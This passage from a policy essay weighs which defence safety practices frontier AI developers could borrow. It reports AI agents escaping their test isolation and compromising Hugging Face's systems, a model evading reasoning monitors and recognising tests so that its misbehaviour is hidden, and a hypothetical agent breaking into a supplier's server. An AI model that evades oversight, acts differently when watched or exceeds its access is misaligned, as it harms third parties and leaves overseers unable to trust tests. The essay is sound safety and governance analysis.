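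The criticism applies less to Anthropic's August report than to the 2024 papers. The report examines how the two models were trained, and describes monitoring during training and the review before Anthropic's own staff use a model, although it still mostly assesses models that already exist. Google DeepMind's promise to keep updating a safety case after release also partly meets what the York researchers want.

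### Does writing a safety case harm clear thinking?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects to making safety cases the main thing developers publish. He expects that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe will harm how they think, much as Leveson feared for engineers. He also doubts that a company would stop if it couldn't make a good case, so its staff would face pressure to produce a bad one. He would prefer a risk report that collects the important evidence on both sides, including incidents and broken commitments, for outsiders to judge.

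One objection is that relying on risk reports is too lenient on developers. If the evidence is thin, a developer may conclude in its risk report that nobody has found a serious danger, which sounds like permission to go ahead. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so thin evidence counts against release. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear this burden, but thinks a weak safety case is unlikely to provoke strong action. He would have developers include a safety case in the risk report, where others could criticise it.

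Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing a badly done safety case. They say a good one collects evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt fears the "paper safety" Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod's safety case. Their reply is right about the method, but Greenblatt is predicting what companies will do with it under commercial pressure, and the Nimrod's safety case is an example of what he expects.

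In a more practical reply, a reader of Redwood Research's blog doubted that a change of name would make researchers write more about extreme dangers. Anthropic's reports partly support this doubt. They use the name Greenblatt prefers, but the August edition still argues for a conclusion, and most of its eight claims say that something bad is unlikely or would do little harm. But it also lists its weaknesses and gives a worse rating than its argument supports, as he would want. Nobody has compared the two formats by giving two teams the same evidence and asking one for a safety case and the other for a risk report, though the experiment would be fairly cheap.

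### Who decides

Unlike a defence contractor, a frontier AI developer usually accepts the risk on its own authority and also writes the standard it must meet. Anthropic's August report records that the company had changed its thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps to develop new biological and chemical weapons since the previous edition. The company may have had good reasons for both changes, but a defence contractor would have needed the ministry's agreement to depart from a clause of the standard.

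Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, is an internal check that most companies lack. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the trust can request an outside review of the company's risk report but had not done so, and recommends that it request one next time.

A developer can still decide against release. If a company shelved a model because it failed the company's own alignment tests, that would be evidence against the view that companies always release their models. It would be weaker evidence about safety cases, because a company can act on a failed test without writing a safety argument. The company would also have set the standard, run the tests and made the decision itself, so outsiders couldn't tell how narrowly the model had failed or whether an earlier model should have failed too.

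Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The Commission can therefore overrule a developer, but a developer can still release a model without the Commission first accepting its safety argument.

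## Which defence practices transfer to frontier AI

Defence practices work partly because of the conditions around them. A ministry can refuse to buy a system, an aircraft has a stated job, and the official who accepts the risk doesn't work for the company that built the system. A frontier AI developer that copies the documents but lacks these conditions may gain little safety. It therefore helps to ask what each practice does in defence, which conditions it depends on, and whether frontier AI meets them.

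### Six practices worth borrowing

| Practice | What it does in defence | What it depends on | Does frontier AI meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named person who is not the builder accepts the risk | Keeps the decision away from people who profit from a "yes" | Power to refuse, and knowledge of how people will use the system | Rarely |
| An independent auditor sees the evidence | Tells the person who decides what the supplier left out | Access, and an appointment the supplier doesn't control | Partly |
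| A hazard log runs from the start of development | Keeps a known danger in view until somebody deals with it | Staff who record dangers early | Yes, if developers choose to |
| Engineers must look for counter-evidence | Finds faults that a search for support would miss | Tests and records in which faults show up | Less and less |
| Users get a short summary of limits | Tells them where the evidence ends | Limits somebody can state, and users who respect them | For business customers, mostly |
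| Unresolved doubt goes to a higher authority | Stops a project team from settling its own hardest questions | An authority that can stop the work, and staff who dare to speak | Partly |

The hazard log is the easiest practice to transfer. The UK Ministry of Defence tells contractors to start safety analysis before a design is mature, while the results can still change it. For frontier AI, that means opening the log before training. A model can do harm long before anyone decides to release it, and a log opened at release would miss that harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's agents, running with reduced safeguards in an internal cybersecurity test, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target it.

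OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

The duty to look for counter-evidence is harder to transfer. Much of what developers know about a model's bad behaviour comes from reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. The Next Web (2026) reported that the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. Other reports suggested that OpenAI had deliberately limited visibility into the model's outputs to improve its capabilities. The company has not confirmed this, and its chief scientist,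 Jakub Pachocki, complained of "confused reporting". Whatever the cause, developers lose a source of counter-evidence when a model's reasoning becomes less readable. The duty to look for counter-evidence should therefore include preserving the means of finding it and recording the reason for any training change that weakens them.

The information set safety summary, a less familiar British document, is a better template for frontier AI than the command summary, which suits an officer who controls one aircraft. A contractor writes it for companies that will build its product into something larger, when the contractor doesn't know enough about the final use to assess the risk to life. A firm that builds hospital software on another company's language model is in much the same position as those companies, and needs to know which languages, tools and lengths of task the developer tested. A summary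 won't stop criminals from misusing the model, so the developer has to enforce the most important limits with software or account checks.

Finding the right person to accept the risk is much harder. In British defence, the person accountable for the risk works for the organisation that will use the system and that employs many of the people the system could hurt. Nobody holds that position for a model with millions of users. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is one candidate. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the company's restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit oversees safety decisions through this committee and can require the company to reduce risks.

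The committee has real formal authority, but can use it only if somebody keeps it informed. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked when the committee had learned of the breaches by OpenAI's agents, and what part it had played in overseeing the investigation and the work with independent auditors. OpenAI also still writes its own acceptance criteria. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework after Astra neared a critical threshold for cyber risk. There may be good reasons to revise a threshold just as a model approaches it, but someone other than OpenAI should judge them.

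A named committee member from outside the company's management might be enough to approve ordinary releases. But a public official should decide whether to release a model that could cause a catastrophe, because most of the people at risk have no agreement with the developer.

Frontier AI developers could copy the rule that employees refer doubts to their superiors with almost no effort. The rule works only if employees believe they can raise a doubt, or answer an auditor's question, without losing their jobs.

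### What the OpenAI dismissals show about independence

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

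According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR.

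The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says she was told she was dismissed for opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the company to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access.

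Outsiders can't tell who is right, and there may be some truth in both accounts. A company has legitimate secrets, and an employee can mishandle them while trying to help an auditor. Either way, the arrangement was weak because METR relied on an OpenAI employee for technical contact, and OpenAI alone decided whether its staff had handled information properly. The dismissals came too late to stop METR's detailed report on the incident, which appeared in late August. They are more likely to affect the next audit, because employees will share less if they are unsure what they are allowed to disclose.

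A British defence contractor can also dismiss its staff, but it has to raise any limits on the auditor's access with the ministry early, so that the two can agree the rules before they are needed. A written list of what employees may tell an auditor, with somebody outside management to settle disputes, would protect both the company's secrets and its employees.

OpenAI went some way towards this in November. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced that four organisations would work inside the company, under protocols covering disputes, conflicts of interest and conversations with staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more detail:

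| Assessor | What it will examine | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site |
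| Goodfire | The internal workings of models | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some lessons |

The worst outcome feared in the letter has not happened, since METR is on the list. The rule on conversations is less reassuring because it gives OpenAI control over a whole class of evidence. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers will at least know that something is missing. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are better than METR's when it reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, since Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review.

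Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but thinks the pilot does not meet that pledge. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers a more demanding standard for comparison, with four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. The second is the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more private information, rely less on what the company tells them, and examine the whole organisation as well as its models. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to conduct audits at the top two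 levels.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and staff to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a separate body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which already do such assessments and stand to gain from demand for them, and this is another reason to have someone check the auditors.

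The pilot's biggest gap is that OpenAI chose its own assessors. A company that will choose the next assessors can discourage criticism without vetoing anything. A regulator could appoint them instead, using money collected from all developers. Governments that buy models can require an audit in the contract without waiting for this. Brundage and colleagues recommend particularly strong requirements for defence.

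### Five practices to avoid or change

A probability matrix lets a programme rank many hazards quickly, but its estimates need support from records or comparable systems. There is no record of AI catastrophes, and even ten years without one would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the annual chance is below about 26 per cent. An assessor could still rate a catastrophe "improbable" without evidence. A developer would do better to list the independent safeguards between the model and the harm, and say what would show that they could all fail together.

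Level-of-rigour tables direct effort towards the software that could do the most damage with the least supervision, which only works if some functions score lower than others. A general-purpose agent with access to email, code and payments would be in the top row for nearly everything it does, and the code analysis required there would reveal as little as it did for the landing network. Developers should still keep the American scheme's rule that unfinished safety work raises the recorded risk.

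Safety case templates save time and help people remember questions they might otherwise forget. Clymer and colleagues suggested turning safety case arguments into hard standards. Feakins and colleagues reject this idea because it gives up the flexibility that makes safety cases useful. An inspector can check fixed rules quickly, and a good writer can't argue around them, but they suit dangers that people already understand. A form written to assess whether criminals could use a model for hacking might not cover a model that breaks out of its own test. Developers can start from templates, provided someone is required to add what the template omits.

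The "no worse than what it replaces" test works when the old method has a measured record, such as a pilot's miss rate. A developer could reasonably compare a model that answers tax questions with a call centre. But for a model that can do weeks of laboratory planning for anyone who asks, the only comparison may be with last year's model, whose risk nobody established either. Also, if each new model is allowed to be 10 per cent riskier than the one before, the tenth successor could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original, even though every comparison looked acceptable.

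The Ministry of Defence buys systems, writes the safety standard for them and houses the regulator. This is tolerable because the people at risk are often its own and the regulator has a separate charter. Governments now buy frontier AI too, but most of the people at risk don't work for them, so a body that doesn't buy the models should judge their release. A department that urgently needs a model for military planning is badly placed to decide whether the public should have it. It may also treat a supplier harshly for reasons unrelated to safety. When Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over permitted uses, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk.

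### How frontier models differ from defence systems

Even the landing network, which performs only one task, needed about 24,300 clean trials to cover its 81 combinations of conditions, or 300 for each. If testers sorted the uses of a general assistant into 1,000 kinds of task, 20 languages and 50 tools, they would have a million combinations to cover. At the same rate they would need 300 million clean trials, and users would invent new tasks before the testing was finished.

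Developers can get around this by selling a narrower product, such as an agent that works only on a customer's own computers, and arguing that this product is safe. Or they can pick one kind of harm and argue that safeguards prevent it whatever the user is doing. Neither argument shows that the model is safe in general, and developers shouldn't claim that it is.

AI agents can also harm people who have no contract with anyone involved, as happened with Hugging Face. Defence has the same problem with villagers near a landing ground, and partly addresses it by requiring a contractor running a service to inform people outside it about activities that might affect their health and safety. An AI developer can't warn everyone its agents might attack, but it can tell victims promptly and publish how to report an incident. The law has to impose this duty because contracts can't create it towards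 strangers.

Frequent releases make old evidence unreliable. The British standard ties a safety case to a particular build of a system and calls for immediate amendment when the build changes, though it allows for judgement because updating documents costs money. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose listing the assumptions behind each finding and having the finding expire automatically when one of them no longer holds. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, so by the end few people may still use the models its team is describing.

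Defence contractors must, as far as is reasonably practicable, make it possible to return to the previous version after a change. This is easier for an AI developer that runs its model on its own servers, because it can switch back in minutes, whereas an army has to recall aircraft. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download can't do this.

### When the model recognises the test

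A frontier model might behave better because it is being inspected, which a landing network can't do. OpenAI's test report (system card) for GPT-6.2 Astra, a model released in November 2026, says the model showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

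The effect on test results is simple to calculate. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *q* of real tasks, recognises a share *r* of tests, and always behaves well when it does. Testers will then see it misbehave in

(1 − *r*) × *q*

of their tests. If an old model misbehaves in 2 per cent of real tasks and recognises half the tests, it fails 10 tests in 1,000. If a new one misbehaves in 4 per cent of real tasks but recognises 80 per cent of the tests, it fails only 8. The new model looks safer although it is twice as dangerous.

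OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. The score alone isn't enough to tell whether the models' behaviour really improved or whether they recognised more of the tasks as simulations.

Clean test results also lose value when a model recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises nine tests in ten, 300 clean tests count as about 30, and the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 1 in 100 to nearly 1 in 10. Testers don't know what share of tests a model recognises. They can count how often its written reasoning mentions a test, but it may recognise one without writing that down.

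A developer might normally rely on monitoring in service to catch problems that tests missed. If a model is better at both recognising tests and evading monitors, testing and monitoring can fail together, just as two sensors can both miss a person in a wet cape.

A model's ability to recognise tests is a problem mainly because it can then behave differently in real use. A model that always suspected a test would behave equally well in both. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real work, and they can also look for evidence outside tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out plans to examine how models behave in evaluations, whether training rewards them for undermining oversight, and whether they try to undermine it during ordinary use inside OpenAI.

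The Military Aviation Authority says that testing is no substitute for assurance during development. This rule transfers to frontier AI, where evidence about how developers trained a model matters even more if the model can recognise tests.

### One release decision

Suppose a developer has built an agent that maintains business computer networks using customers' passwords, and hopes to run a million tasks a month. Before training began, its staff opened a hazard log, and one entry reads "agent enters a computer that the customer doesn't own". During a test on a practice network, the agent finds a password in an old file and uses it to log in to a supplier's server. The staff add the incident to the entry and change the training.

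The new version completes 3,000 test tasks without an intrusion, which seems to put the rate below 1 in 1,000. An auditor appointed by a regulator then reads the records and finds that in 2,400 of the tasks, the agent had written that it might be in a test. The other 600 tasks support only a weaker limit of 1 in 200.

The company's own staff have given the agent 20,000 real tasks. It tried to enter an outside computer twice, and both times a conventional filter, which lets it contact only listed addresses, blocked the attempt. That suggests a rate of about 1 attempt per 10,000 tasks, and at 95 per cent confidence no more than about 3. At a million tasks a month, the agent could make up to about 300 attempts a month.

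The head of product says the filter worked, so the release can go ahead. The auditor replies that the company keeps an accurate list of its own addresses, while a customer's list may be years out of date and include machines that now belong to somebody else. They can't settle the point, so it goes to the named official at the regulator who accepts the risk. The official refuses a general release but allows a trial with 50 customers and 10,000 tasks a month. At the upper limit, that means about three attempts a month, few enough for people to investigate every one. Customers receive this summary:

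- Keep the address filter on, and check the list every week.
- Expect the agent to try to reach an unlisted computer up to 3 times in 10,000 tasks.
- Do not connect hospital or industrial equipment. Nobody has tested the agent on it.
- This approval covers one version and ends after three months, or as soon as an attempt gets past the filter.

Five weeks later the company retrains the agent to fix its poor handling of German error messages. The approval no longer applies, so customers stay on the old version while the developer repeats the tests and the auditor compares the results task by task.

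The calculations here are no harder than those for the landing aircraft. The decision is sensible because, although a break-in at a supplier is serious, people can detect it, stop it and repair most of the damage. If the hazard were an agent that helped somebody make a pathogen, a three-month trial would be an unacceptable way to test the safeguards.

### Too slow, or too weak?

Many developers would consider defence safety practices too slow. Work on the aviation standard for machine learning and on the revision of MIL-STD-882E has gone on for years. Waiting for standards like these might not make anyone safer, because a developer that waited could lose its customers to a less careful rival.

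The complaint is fair about the writing of standards but much weaker about the practices. A developer can start a hazard log in an afternoon. On the X-62A, engineers changed flight-critical software within hours because a trusted monitor backed it up. The UK Ministry of Defence allows contractors to develop software quickly if they manage changes more carefully, and suggests that automated updates may help. Developers also already accept some overhead for safety. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

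Independent review is the slow part, and four months is too long to delay every update. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose examining slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes decisions, in periodic deep reviews. Automated checks would monitor the model continuously, and a major release or serious incident would trigger a fresh review.

The opposite objection is that defence methods are too weak for catastrophic risk. Feakins and colleagues, at York, discuss a version from Bowen and colleagues, who argue that evaluators need to confirm only one compelling safety case, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues reply that British defence keeps reviewing a system until its disposal. They describe the standard correctly, but reviewing a system in service helps only if people survive its failures well enough to learn from them. Britain could reform military aviation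 after 14 people died aboard a Nimrod aircraft, but nobody should plan to reform AI safety after a catastrophe that kills millions.

HSE's limit on the risk of major accidents also supports this objection. HSE treats an accident that kills 50 people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its likelihood is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If the limit fell in proportion to the deaths, an accident that killed 5,000 would have to be rarer than 1 in 500,000 a year. No developer can show that for a frontier model by testing, and the other evidence is far too weak to make up the difference.

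Defence practice assigns responsibility for acting when proof of safety is missing, although it can't supply that proof. A supplier that can't explain a gap in its evidence must take it to an official with the authority to refuse approval. For the most dangerous AI capabilities, that official would often have to refuse release or restrict the model to a few supervised users. A government that created this role would have to accept the refusals, even if its own companies lost their lead over foreign rivals as a result.
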